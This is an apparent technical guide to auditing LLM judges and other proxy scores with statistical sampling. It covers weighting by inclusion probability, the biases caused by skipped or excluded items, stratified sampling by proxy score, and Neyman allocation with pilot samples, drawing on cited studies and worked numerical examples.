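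Skalnes and Oberst also tested the method with a deliberately bad predictor. They took a model that predicted whether survey respondents approved of Donald Trump and shifted its outputs until average predicted approval was 65%, when the true figure was 30%. They used this model both to choose respondents and to correct the estimate. The 90% confidence intervals still contained the true value 87.7% of the time, but the typical error was 86% larger than with simple random sampling. The same shift in predictions about Joe Biden inflated average approval by 35%, and in that case the method's error was still 11% smaller than with simple random sampling. So a moderately biased proxy can still be useful for choosing items, but a team that suspects its proxy is very bad should keep the inclusion probabilities close to equal.

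Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates and use them to infer the true rate of bad items. Chen and colleagues prove that the classical version has a larger variance than score-based correction in large samples. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the error rates to plausible ranges and accept some bias in return for lower variance. Their basic method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. This may suit a team that wants the best single estimate of a failure rate, but it suits an audit less well because the added bias depends on the judge's true error rates, which the audit is meant to measure.

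#### One correction for each group

The guarantee covers the average of the pool the team sampled, but not comparisons within that pool. In the previous section's example, system A has an average proxy score of 0.78 and system B has 0.74, but the proxy over-rates A by 0.10 and B by 0.02. If the team splits its labels evenly between the systems and computes one correction from all of them, it subtracts about 0.06 from both scores, and A still leads by 0.72 to 0.68. Computing a separate correction for each system gives 0.68 for A and 0.72 for B, which is the right order.

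Mozer shows that the error from a shared correction equals the difference between the two groups' mean residuals, however many labels the team buys. A similar problem arises if the provider updates the judge partway through an audit. Residuals from the old version are then weak evidence about scores from the new one, so the team should score the whole pool, including the labelled items, with a single version.

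### Choosing items by risk score at Pinterest

Pinterest measures how many of its users' views go to content that breaks a given policy. Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain very few. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples content every day and labels it.

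Pinterest's safety models give each piece of content a risk score s, and its logs record the number of views C. The sampling weight of an item is

C^ν × (s^γ + ε).

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant ε keeps items with very low risk scores selectable. New content may not have a score yet, so the system fills in a value such as the day's median. An item's probability of selection at each draw is its sampling weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The estimator divides each sampled item's contribution by that probability.

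The risk score affects only how likely the system is to select an item. A separate LLM then labels the item by reading it alongside the policy, so content with a high risk score counts as a violation only if the LLM finds one. If the safety models get worse, the confidence interval usually widens, but the estimate doesn't systematically shift. When Pinterest updates a safety model, it checks this by computing one estimate with the old scores and another with the new scores. The two estimates should agree within sampling error.

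In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as when the company sampled by views alone. But this sampling also gives some items very large weights, and Dobi and colleagues warn that a few of them can dominate a day's estimate. Keeping every probability above zero is enough for the proof, but a probability of one in a million isn't much use to a team that labels thousands of items.

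Weighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. The LLM's label is still a proxy score, and the random subsample that Pinterest sends to human reviewers is the gold-label audit. On test sets labelled by policy experts, the LLM's accuracy was within about 3% of human agents' accuracy. But more labels from the same LLM wouldn't fix problems with labelling quality or changes in the mix of topics, which Dobi and colleagues report cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does in many policy areas.

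### What breaks the guarantee

If a reviewer chooses answers because they look interesting, nobody knows the inclusion probabilities, so the weights can't be calculated. The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. Pavlou and colleagues explain that leaving out complex cases makes a diagnostic test look better, while leaving out clear-cut ones makes it look worse. They cite two reviews that compared studies with and without consecutive recruitment of patients. One found that non-consecutive recruitment overstated accuracy by about 50%, and the other found no clear effect.

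An audit can include hand-picked items if the team fixes the list before it draws the random sample. Each item on the list has an inclusion probability of 1 and a weight of 1, like the flagged items in the worked example, so it represents only itself. The team must draw the random sample from all the remaining items.

**Auditors who skip hard cases.** An item's real chance of getting a label is its inclusion probability multiplied by the chance that the auditor answers, which the team doesn't control. Suppose the auditors in the worked example skip three of the nine unflagged bad items because they are difficult, and label everything else. The team then has six bad items among 177. If it scales these up to 9,000, it estimates 305 missed items instead of 450, and the estimated share caught rises from 64% to 72%.

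In a test on housing prices, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) made expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely as normal to be labelled. Every method tested gave biased results, including the classical analysis of labelled data alone, and the bias generally grew with the multiplier. Score-based correction doesn't help because it also uses the wrong weights.

The standard adjustment divides each item's weight by the response rate in its group of similar items. It assumes that skipped items resemble the labelled ones in their group. Gravitt and colleagues had to assume this for the 256 of 582 referred women who never came for colposcopy. A team can avoid the assumption by computing the result twice, first treating every skipped item as bad and then as good. In the example, this gives a range of 64% to 73%. With many skipped items, the range may be too wide to be useful.

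Getting the missing labels is better. The team can forbid skipping and offer a "hard to judge" box next to the rating, or send skipped items to a more senior auditor. If there are too many skipped items to label, the team can label a random share of them, as long as it knows the share and adjusts the weights. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) uses a second stage of this kind, adjudication, to handle errors in human labels. The method requires the probabilities at both stages to be known by design and bounded away from zero.

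**Strata with no labels.** Sometimes the team deliberately excludes part of the pool, perhaps because a customer's data is confidential or low-scoring answers seem unimportant. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) calls the deliberate exclusion of units above or below a threshold *cut-off sampling*. If the auditors in the worked example had labelled only flagged items, they would have found none that the proxy missed, and its catch rate would have appeared to be 100%.

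The gap is easier to overlook with score-based correction, because the formula still produces a plausible number. Each excluded item contributes its uncorrected proxy score, which amounts to assuming that the proxy is right on average in that part of the pool. In the running example, excluding the top decile would hide the fault completely.

Extra labels on items outside the group being measured may not help. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) describes an audit of a clothing-image classifier's errors on pictures rotated by 20 degrees. Labelling both original and rotated pictures met the required precision, but given the assumed limit on how far the two kinds could differ, no number of labels on the original pictures alone was enough.

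A stratum can also end up empty by chance. In a random sample of 300, a stratum that holds 0.1% of the pool has a 74% chance of getting no labels. The estimate for the whole pool is still unbiased, but the team learns nothing about the empty stratum. The team can prevent this by reserving some labels for that stratum in advance.

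## Stratifying the sample by proxy score

A simple random sample leaves the number of labels in each part of the score range to chance. In the running example, a sample of 300 would usually include between 20 and 40 answers from the top decile. With 20, a test of that decile would detect the shift of −0.20 about 85% of the time, and with 40 about 99% of the time. The team can instead divide the pool into score bands, called strata, and draw a fixed number of answers from each. This often makes estimates for the whole pool more precise too.

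Survey statisticians have stratified samples since at least the 1930s. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) applied the method to LLM evaluation in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They divided the range of automatic scores into ten bands of equal size, sampled each band separately and combined the results with a score-based correction.

### The procedure

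1. Score every item in the pool and sort the items by proxy score.
2. Cut the sorted list into bands at quantiles, and record how many items each band contains.
3. Divide the labels among the bands. Under proportional allocation, a band with 10% of the pool gets 10% of the labels, so each decile in the running example gets 30.
4. Draw a simple random sample within each band and send it to the auditors.
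5. Average the gold labels or residuals in each band. Then combine the band averages, weighting each by its band's share of the pool.

The team should settle the bands and the number of labels in each before it sees any gold labels. Let W(b) be band b's share of the pool, n(b) its number of labels, m(b) the sample mean in the band and s(b) the sample standard deviation. Then

stratified mean = sum of W(b) × m(b)

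standard error = √(sum of W(b)² × s(b)² / n(b)).

If the sample includes a large fraction of the items in a band, the band's term in the second formula also needs the factor 1 − n(b)/N(b), where N(b) is the total number of items in the band.

When the allocation is exactly proportional, every item has the same inclusion probability, so the stratified mean equals the unweighted average of the labels. The standard error still needs the stratified formula, because the formula for a simple random sample usually overstates it and so hides the precision gained by stratifying.

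### What proportional allocation removes

The variance of any quantity over the pool splits into two parts. The within-band part measures how much items differ from their own band's mean μ(b). The between-band part measures how far the band means are from the pool mean μ. If σ(b) is the true standard deviation in band b,

total variance = sum of W(b) × σ(b)² + sum of W(b) × (μ(b) − μ)².

With a simple random sample of n items, the variance of the estimate is the total variance divided by n. Some of that variance arises because a sample can contain too many or too few high-scoring items by chance. Proportional allocation makes each score band's share of the sample match its share of the population, which removes the between-band part and leaves only the within-band variance divided by n.

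Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, derive this result for the accuracy of a classifier and illustrate it with an extreme case. If the classifier is right about every item in one stratum and wrong about every item in another, one label from each is enough to calculate its exact accuracy. If it is equally accurate in every stratum, stratifying doesn't help, and it can make the estimate slightly worse when the strata contain very few items. This loss is negligible in a pool of thousands.

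The gain therefore depends on which quantity the team averages. Suppose again that scores in the running example are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. Gold labels rise with the proxy score, so their band means differ a lot, and the between-band part is about 32% of their variance. The mean residual is zero in nine deciles and −0.20 in the tenth, so the between-band part is only about 4% of the variance of the residuals. With 300 labels, the standard errors of the estimated average gold label are:

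| | Simple random sample | 30 labels per decile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold labels alone | 0.0210 | 0.0174 |
| Score-based correction | 0.0177 | 0.0173 |

Stratifying is worth about 140 extra labels when the estimate uses gold labels alone, but about 12 with score-based correction, where all the sampling error comes from the residuals.

If the proxy over-rates every answer by the same amount, the residuals have no between-band variance, so stratifying them gains nothing. Stratifying would still remove about 37% of the variance for gold labels alone.

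Stratification can still be a reasonable choice for an audit. Subtracting the proxy score from the gold label already uses most of the information in the score, and stratifying uses much the same information. The team can also estimate the overall mean residual by subtracting the pool's average proxy score, which it knows exactly, from the stratified mean of the gold labels. The standard error is then 0.0174 instead of 0.0173.

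In the running example, however, stratifying raises the power of the test of the overall mean residual only from about 20% to 21%. Its practical benefit is that it guarantees 30 labels in the top decile.

### Proxies that err unevenly

Real proxies can have much more between-band variation in their residuals. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, used ChatGPT to score 5,294 essays from a trial of a literacy programme for young pupils. Human graders had already scored all of them. ChatGPT was too lenient throughout, and most lenient with the essays it scored highest. These are the figures for the control group:

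| ChatGPT's score | Essays | Mean residual | Variance of residuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | 911 | −0.46 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 909 | −0.72 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 512 | −1.12 | 0.62 |
| 5–7 | 309 | −1.75 | 0.77 |

Weighted by band size, the within-band part of the variance is 0.62 and the between-band part is 0.17, so proportional allocation would remove about 21% of the variance of the estimated mean residual. Mozer and colleagues report a similar reduction, both when estimating the programme's effect from 30% of the essays and on a second collection of 25,996 essays by older students. They attribute the pattern to regression to the mean, in which the highest scores tend to be too high and the lowest too low. In simulations where the errors had the same average and spread in every stratum, stratifying gave no benefit but did very little harm.

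For the second collection they stratified by length as well as by score, which separated the errors further. Among the essays with the highest scores, ChatGPT over-rated the short ones by 3.38 points on average and the long ones by 2.18. But only 34 short essays were in the top score band. Under proportional allocation, an audit with 300 labels would give that stratum 0.4 of a label, so the auditors would have to merge it with a neighbouring stratum or reserve some labels for it.

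Choosing between stratifications is hard because nobody knows the residuals before the audit. Mozer and colleagues suggest comparing them by how much the average proxy score differs between strata, which requires no gold labels. This is a reasonable guide to how much gold labels differ between strata, but it can mislead about residuals. In the running example, nearly all the variance of the proxy scores lies between deciles, but only 4% of the variance of the residuals does. Earlier audits of a similar pool are better evidence, if the team has them.

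### Stratification and correction do much the same job

Fisch and colleagues tested their method on AI-written summaries, with human labels for whether the source document supported each summary. With 300 labels, it gave a confidence interval about as narrow as a simple random sample of 600 labels would give without proxy scores. This version of the method combined stratification, a separately tuned correction in each band, and an unequal division of the labels. The study compared it with correction alone but not with a stratified sample that used no correction, so it doesn't show whether the correction was needed once the sample was stratified.

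*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) grouped images by how likely an image classifier was to be right about them. The gain in precision over simple random sampling ranged from none on one dataset to tenfold on another. Once the sample was stratified, estimates with and without score-based correction performed similarly.

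Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, ran this comparison on evaluations of language models. They took datasets in which people had already judged every item, hid the judgments, and revealed only those for the items each sampling method selected. They then compared each estimate with the true average for the full set. They repeated this many times to calculate the mean squared error, which for an unbiased estimate equals its variance.

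Three of the datasets record which of two responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two LLM judges, from Mistral and Qwen, supplied the proxy scores. Because judges can favour a response for its position, each judge scored every pair in both orders, and Liu and colleagues averaged the results. They also estimated a difference between two groups of Arena pairs, which made eight preference comparisons in all. The remaining data came from 19 question-answering systems that cite evidence for their answers. Each system answered the same 1,000 questions, and people judged whether the evidence supported each answer.

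In the main experiments, the labeling budget covered a quarter of the items. Liu and colleagues divided the scores into ten bins of equal size, separately within any natural groups such as HelpSteer3's four task types, and allocated the labels proportionally. Their reference method was the stratified mean of the human labels, with no correction.

Without score bins, the squared error in the preference comparisons was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large as with them. For at least ten of the 19 question-answering systems, it was more than twice as large, and for one it was 2.96 times as large. These ratios should roughly hold for audits that label a much smaller share of the pool, because under proportional allocation the sampling fraction changes both errors by the same factor. In a large pool, a ratio of 1.62 means a simple random sample needs 62% more labels than a stratified one for the same precision.

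A control experiment showed that the gain came from information in the scores. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the items and binned the items by the shuffled scores, the errors with and without stratification were within about 0.1% of each other on average.

Liu and colleagues then added a linear correction, which adjusts each bin's average when the sampled items have unusually high or low scores for that bin. Even the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%, and they found it using human labels for every item, which no real audit would have. Corrections fitted to the sampled labels did worse. In the preference comparisons, fitting a separate coefficient in each bin increased the error by roughly 3% to 9%. A more cautious version shared one coefficient across the bins in each group. Across all the comparisons, its error ranged from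 2.5% lower to 0.5% higher than with no correction.

Correction does help without bins, however. In the preference comparisons, a fitted linear correction without bins reduced the squared error by 5% to 38%, almost exactly what ten bins achieved without correction. The two methods are largely substitutes because scores vary little within a narrow band, so once the sample has the right number of items from each band, there is little left to adjust. Similarly, in the table for the running example, correction barely changes the standard error once there are 30 labels per decile.

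This is good evidence about estimating an average, but the 19 systems answered the same questions and used the same automatic scorer, so they aren't 19 independent tests. The study also measured errors in estimates of the average human judgment, not the power to find a faulty band. Its main lesson for an audit is that a team can report a stratified mean without fitting anything. The team still needs the residuals in each band to see where the proxy goes wrong.

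### How many bands

Precision improves quickly with the first few bands and then hardly at all. If scores are evenly spread and gold labels rise linearly with them, K bands of equal size leave 1/K² of the variance in scores within bands, so two bands remove 75% of that variance, five remove 96% and ten remove 99%. Adding bands does not reduce the scatter of gold labels around the line. If the proxy is right on average and the running example's other figures hold, going from one band to five reduces the variance of the average gold label by 36%, and going from five to ten reduces it by less than another 2%.

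Kumar and Raj found much the same when they tried every number of strata from two to ten. Adding strata did not always help, and above a moderate number it made little difference.

More bands can still help locate a fault. With five bands in the running example, the top band would mix the faulty decile with a sound one, and its mean residual would be −0.10. Even with 60 labels instead of 30, a test of that band would have about 69% power, compared with 95% for the top decile alone. Five bands are enough for a team that only wants the overall average, but a team that suspects the top decile should make it a separate band.

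The number of labels limits the number of bands, because each band needs at least two labels to estimate the spread within it. An estimate from only two is very unreliable. If residuals follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation calculated from two of them is less than half the true value 38% of the time. Pass/fail labels can be worse. If experts would pass 90% of the answers in a band, two labels agree 82% of the time, and the estimated spread is then zero. These errors partly average out over many bands, but not in a test of a single band.

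In one example from Liu and colleagues, using too many bins also made the estimate itself worse. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, ten bins in each of the four task groups made 40 strata, and 30 of those received only two labels. With the Qwen judge's scores, ten bins reduced the squared error to 0.640 of its value without bins, while five bins reduced it to 0.623, probably because the two-label minimum and rounding pushed the ten-bin allocation away from proportional. The difference is small, and it doesn't mean that ten bins are too many for every audit with 100 labels. Ten bins beat five for all 19 question-answering systems, which had no separate groups, with only 50 labels per system. The choice of bins should therefore depend on the number of labels per stratum, counting the strata in every group. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten bins, or fewer when labels are scarce.

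### Where to cut

Quantile cuts give every band the same number of items, so proportional allocation also gives each band the same number of labels. Cutting at fixed scores instead, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, puts nearly the whole pool in one band and leaves others almost empty if most scores are close to 1.

Kumar and Raj compared seven ways of drawing the boundaries on three datasets, and none was best on all of them. On a large collection of news articles, bands of equal width did best under proportional allocation, reducing the variance by 40–45% in some cases, while the worst method reduced it by about 10%. On another dataset, bands of equal size did slightly better than the other methods. Fogliato and colleagues chose boundaries with k-means clustering, which groups items so that predicted accuracy varies as little as possible within each group. This gives the most precise estimate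 under proportional allocation if the predictions are good.

No method of setting the cuts is reliably best, so it is sensible to choose one based on how the team uses the scores. Suppose the team sends out answers scored above 0.8 without review. In the running example, the ninth decile runs from 0.74 to 0.82, so it mixes reviewed and unreviewed answers. Adding a cut at 0.8 separates them. Fixed cuts also make it easier to compare one month's audit with the next, because quantiles move when the distribution of scores changes.

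Tied scores complicate quantile cuts. An LLM judge that marks out of ten may give half the pool an 8, and no cut can separate those answers by score. When scores are discrete, Fisch and colleagues make each distinct score a stratum. Liu and colleagues cut the sorted list at exact quantiles, so tied items can land in different strata. Both approaches are valid if the team fixes the strata before labelling, but strata that split a tie are harder to interpret. Neither approach helps much with a judge that gives nearly every item the same score, as the newer Mistral-Small judge did.

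If the team keeps tied items together, it must weight each band by its actual size. The essay bands in the table above are nominal quartiles, but because so many essays have the same score, they contain 34%, 34%, 19% and 12% of the control group. Weighting by those shares gives a mean residual of −0.83. Assuming that each band contained a quarter of the essays would give −1.01, and labeling more essays would not correct the error.

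## Dividing the labels among strata

Proportional allocation does not account for how much the items in a band vary. This does not matter in the running example, because the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 in every decile. If one band varies much more than the others, its average is less certain, and extra labels there improve the overall estimate more than extra labels elsewhere.

### Neyman allocation

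The variance of a stratified mean is the sum of W(b)² × σ(b)² / n(b) over the bands, where W(b) is a band's share of the pool, σ(b) its standard deviation and n(b) its number of labels. One more label in band b reduces the total by roughly

W(b)² × σ(b)² / n(b)².

If this figure is larger in one band than in another, moving a label to the band with the larger figure reduces the variance. The best division therefore makes it equal in every band, which means that n(b) is proportional to W(b) × σ(b). With n labels in all,

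n(b) = n × W(b) × σ(b) / (sum of W × σ over all bands).

This is *Neyman allocation*, named after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It gives the estimate a variance of (sum of W × σ)² / n, compared with (sum of W × σ²) / n under proportional allocation. The two variances are equal only if every band has the same standard deviation.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity the team averages. For a plain stratified mean, that quantity is the gold label. Mozer and colleagues show that the same rule applies to score-corrected estimates, with σ as the standard deviation of the residuals.

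In a variant of the running example, scores and gold labels run from 0 to 2, since a standard deviation of 0.6 wouldn't fit on the original scale. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.6 in the top decile and 0.2 elsewhere. W × σ is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the top decile and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the rest, so the top decile gets a quarter of the 300 labels, or 75, and each of the other nine deciles gets 25. With this Neyman allocation, the variance of the overall mean residual is 0.24²/300 = 0.000192, which is 20% lower than the 0.072/300 = 0.000240 from proportional allocation.

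The possible gain is often much smaller. If the largest standard deviation is r times the smallest, Neyman allocation can reduce the variance by at most ((r − 1)/(r + 1))², however many strata there are. This limit is 11% when r is 2 and 25% when r is 3. Kim calculates savings of up to 12.9% when an LLM explains 80% of the variance of human ratings in one stratum and 10% in another, which equals this limit. In the essay data from the literacy trial, the residuals varied by similar amounts in all four score bands, so Neyman allocation would have gained only about 0.2%.

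The possible gain is usually even smaller with pass/fail labels. Their standard deviation is 0.5 when half the items pass and 0.3 when 90% do. If every band has a pass rate between 10% and 90%, the gain can't exceed about 6%. Large gains require bands where nearly all items pass or nearly all fail.

### Unequal costs and whole numbers

When labels cost more in some bands than in others, the best quota for band b is proportional to W(b) × σ(b) / √c(b), where c(b) is the cost of one label in that band. The SAS procedure documented in *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* implements this rule for survey samples. Quadrupling the cost of a band's labels halves its quota relative to the other bands.

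Suppose that top-decile answers in the variant are long and take experts four times as long to judge as the rest, and that the team has time for 300 units of work, where one unit is the time needed to judge an answer outside the top decile. The rule gives 30 labels to the top decile and 180 to the rest. Keeping the earlier ratio of one to three would give about 43 and 129 labels in the same time, and the variance would be 12% higher.

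The formula rarely produces whole numbers, and it can assign a small band more labels than it has items. Wright (2016) describes exact methods that respect a minimum and a maximum for each band. They start from the minimums and add labels one at a time. Going from n(b) to n(b) + 1 labels reduces the variance by W(b)² × σ(b)² / (n(b) × (n(b) + 1)), so each new label goes to the band with the largest reduction among those that still have unlabelled items. *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints* (Wright, 2019) extends this to unequal costs by choosing the largest reduction per unit of cost. The division is then optimal for the money spent whenever sampling stops, which helps if the budget may change.

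### When the assumed spread is wrong

These calculations need the standard deviations, which the team doesn't know before the audit. The table below shows the results for the variant when the designer assumes different standard deviations for the top decile, while the true value remains 0.6 and the assumption for the other deciles is correct. The last column assumes that the proxy over-rates the top decile by 0.20.

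| Assumed standard deviation | Labels in top decile | Variance of overall mean, against proportional | Power to detect the top-decile shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 16 | +41% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 0% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 43 | −13% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 75 | −20% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 92 | −19% | 89% |

Assuming too little spread in the top decile raises the variance much more than assuming too much. Any quota between 30 and 150 labels would beat proportional allocation here. In the opposite case, where the designer assumes a standard deviation of 0.6 for the top decile but the true value is 0.2, as in the other deciles, the variance rises by only 12%. The top decile is a small part of the pool, so giving it too many labels takes few from each of the others.

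The table also shows that a bad quota weakens the test of the band more than the headline estimate suggests. If the designer assumes that high-scoring answers are all alike, the audit has about a one-in-four chance of finding the fault in them.

### Quotas from the judge's own confidence

An auditor can estimate the missing standard deviations from the proxy if its probabilities are accurate. If a judge gives an answer a 0.99 probability of being correct, a pass/fail label for it should have a standard deviation of √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.1. At a probability of 0.5, the standard deviation should be 0.5. Allocating labels by these estimates therefore puts more of them on answers the judge is unsure about.

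Liu and colleagues compared such quotas with proportional ones, keeping the ten score bins, the total number of labels and the stratified mean the same. For preference data, they used the judge's separate probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss. A guaranteed tie and an even chance of a win or a loss both give an expected score of 0.5, but only the second implies that human verdicts will vary.

The quotas reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% cut to a 71.7% rise. For the system with the largest cut, human verdicts were identical within each of the five lowest-scoring strata, so labels there were wasted and the rule correctly moved them elsewhere.

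In the worst case, answers in the highest-scoring stratum scored almost 1, so the rule cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to five. But people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported by their evidence, which gives a standard deviation of 0.42. By the variance formula, the stratum's contribution to the squared error rose more than sixfold. This is the same mistake as assuming 0.1 in the variant above, and it is especially bad for an audit because the rule assigns fewer labels where the proxy is confident, and the purpose of the audit is to find confident scores that are wrong.

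There was less room for improvement on the preference comparisons. Even ideal quotas, calculated from all the human labels, would have reduced the squared error by only 1.0% to 3.3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena. With the judge-based quotas, the error on those two datasets ranged from 0.4% lower to 3.9% higher. On HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, the judge-based quotas reduced the error by 7.1% out of a possible 11.1%, but by only 2.6% when the budget covered 5% of the items instead of a quarter.

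To test whether overconfidence was the cause, Liu and colleagues sharpened the judges' probabilities, so that 0.8 became about 0.94, and recomputed the quotas. The squared error rose in 26 of 27 configurations. Softening the probabilities, so that 0.8 became about 0.67, reduced the error in 20. The configurations share data, so the results aren't independent, but the direction is clear. Softening also moved the quotas closer to proportional in 25 configurations, and in one case it reduced the error even though the scores matched human averages less well. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from less extreme quotas.

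Judge-based quotas also identified the best system less often, even though they lowered the error for most systems. With 250 labels per system, they picked out the best of the 19 systems 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for proportional quotas. They raised the squared error of the best system's estimate by 51%, one of the two largest increases.

Predicted spread can work well if its source is suitable. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model to predict where a larger model from the same family would answer inconsistently. It grouped questions by how much the small model's repeated answers differed in meaning, and based the quotas on those differences. The error measure averaged 83.7%, against 82.8% for quotas based on the true variances (lower is better). This result comes from one pair of related models, so it doesn't show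 that a judge's stated confidence will track disagreement among experts.

### What a pilot costs

The other way to learn the standard deviations is to run a *pilot*, a first batch of gold labels that the team uses to set quotas for the rest. In *Cost estimates available*, a tutorial for the software library glide, a team with $6,000 has experts and an LLM judge both label 150 conversations, which costs $1,507.50, or about a quarter of the budget. The team uses that pilot to decide how to split money between the judge and the experts, but a pilot for setting quotas among strata has the same kind of cost. A second round of labelling also takes time, since the experts have to wait for the new quotas.

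Liu and colleagues spent a fifth of the labels on the pilot, or two per stratum if that was more. With 50 labels and ten strata, the two-per-stratum minimum used 40% of the labels. Putting at least two labels in each of HelpSteer3's 40 strata in both rounds would take at least 160, so a pilot was impossible with 100.

A small pilot also gives poor estimates. If residuals follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation estimated from five of them will usually fall between 35% and 167% of the true value. Noise this large makes bands with equal standard deviations appear to differ, and Neyman allocation then shifts labels toward the bands with higher estimates.

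Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, calculated when quotas based on a pilot do worse than an even split. They studied experiments with a treatment group and a control group, whose variance formula has the same form as that of an audit with two bands of equal size. With normal data and a pilot of 20, the pilot-based quotas did worse whenever the ratio of the true standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range was 0.81 to 1.23. Data with many extreme values need larger pilots. In the ten completed field experiments they examined, the two groups often had very similar standard deviations, so a small pilot would probably not have helped.

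With pass/fail labels, if every pilot item in a band passes, the band's estimated standard deviation is zero and Neyman's formula gives it no further labels. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, simulated designs based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30, the average loss from using pilot estimates in Neyman's formula was infinite in six of nine cases, because some simulated pilots left a group with no observations in the main experiment. In a stratified design the loss was finite but reached 72%. An even split lost at most 5.6% in any of the designs, so a pilot could have gained little over it.

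For a total of n observations, Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3), or about 100 out of 1,000. The same rule gives 45 for an audit of 300, although Yamin derived it for two groups. Spread over ten deciles, 45 labels come to four or five per decile, about the number that gave such unreliable estimates above.

### Reusing the pilot labels

After the second round, the team can average all the labels in each band from both rounds. This *pooling* is unbiased if the team fixed both rounds' quotas in advance, but it can be biased if the pilot's results determined the second quota.

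Suppose that 90% of the answers in a band would pass, and the team starts with a pilot of five labels. If all five pass, the team assumes the band is uniform and adds only five more. If any fail, it adds 45. All five pass 59% of the time, and the pooled pass rate then averages 95%, because the lucky pilot makes up half the sample. The rest of the time, the pooled rate averages 88.6%, because the 45 new labels dilute the unlucky pilot. Overall, the estimate averages 92.4% instead of 90%.

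In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the 19 systems, the bias from pooling reached 1.8 percentage points. Nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. An audit that reports a divergence whenever such an interval excludes zero could therefore have a false alarm rate of up to 25% instead of 5%.

Bias explains only part of the low coverage. When Liu and colleagues gave the intervals the correct width, coverage rose to between 87% and 95%, and subtracting the bias as well brought it to about 95% for every system. The estimated widths were unreliable because the learned quotas left some strata with few labels. In a small sample of pass/fail labels, the estimated variance is often far too low and occasionally very high.

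The team can avoid the bias by weighting the pilot labels separately. One method gives each pilot item an inclusion probability of 1, like a hand-picked item, so that it represents only itself, and uses the second sample to represent the rest of the band. The estimate is unbiased because the quotas for the second sample are fixed once the pilot is over, and that sample is drawn at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses this method.

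However, this method wastes most of the information in the pilot. In a band of 10,000 answers, five pilot labels represent only those five answers, and the second sample represents the other 9,995. Liu and colleagues found that when a fifth of the labels went to the pilot and the quotas stayed proportional, the squared error was about 19% higher than without a pilot. In the running example, whose pool is far larger than the sample, the increase would be 25%.

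A better method is to fix the pilot's weight in advance. If the team planned 30 labels in a band and used six in the pilot, the pilot average gets a weight of about 0.2 and the second sample's average gets about 0.8, whatever the second quota is. In small pools the weights need an adjustment. Each average is unbiased and the weights don't depend on the results, so the combined estimate is unbiased too. If the second quota is 24, as planned, the estimate equals the ordinary average of all 30 labels and the pilot doesn't reduce precision.

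Fixed weights remove the bias but don't correct for bad quotas. With learned quotas, the fixed-weight estimate had a lower squared error than a one-round proportional sample for only one of the 19 systems, and its intervals still contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. Pooling had a lower error than the proportional sample for 14 systems, despite its bias. But quotas based on the judge's scores alone, with the same pilot and pooling, gave a lower error than the learned quotas for all 19. Using the pilot's results to set the quotas therefore made the estimates worse, although its labels were still useful as data for those estimates.

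### Limiting the damage

A minimum quota prevents the worst failures only if it is large enough. Liu and colleagues required at least two labels per stratum, but the quota of five that caused the 71.7% rise met that minimum. If every stratum gets at least half its proportional quota, the variance is at most twice what it would be under proportional allocation. With a floor of one-fifth, it could be up to five times as large.

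Another safeguard is to *shrink* the quotas towards proportional ones, for instance by averaging the two. In the variant, if the designer correctly assumes 0.6, the top decile then gets about 53 labels and the variance falls by 17% instead of 20%. If the designer wrongly assumes 0.1, the top decile gets about 23 labels and the variance rises by 14% instead of 41%.

Liu and colleagues tested a similar safeguard in pilot experiments. When they allocated a fifth of the labels proportionally and only the rest by the judge's confidence, the number of systems with lower error than under proportional allocation rose from 13 to 17, and the largest increase in error fell from 71.7% to 25%. These quotas don't depend on any human label, so pooling is unbiased and a team could collect all the labels in one round.

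Shrinking also helps learned quotas, though less dependably. Averaging them with the judge-based quotas reduced the error, compared with judge-based quotas alone, for 17 of the 19 systems but only one of the eight preference comparisons. The pooled intervals still contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Yamin's method adjusts the amount of shrinkage to the evidence. It computes a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and, for two groups, applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. After a small pilot, the intervals are wide and their midpoints are similar, so the split stays close to even. In the simulations, its average loss was never more than 0.09 percentage points above that of an even split. With 500 pilot observations, it achieved 47% of the possible gain in the stratified design, compared with 31% for the plain formula.

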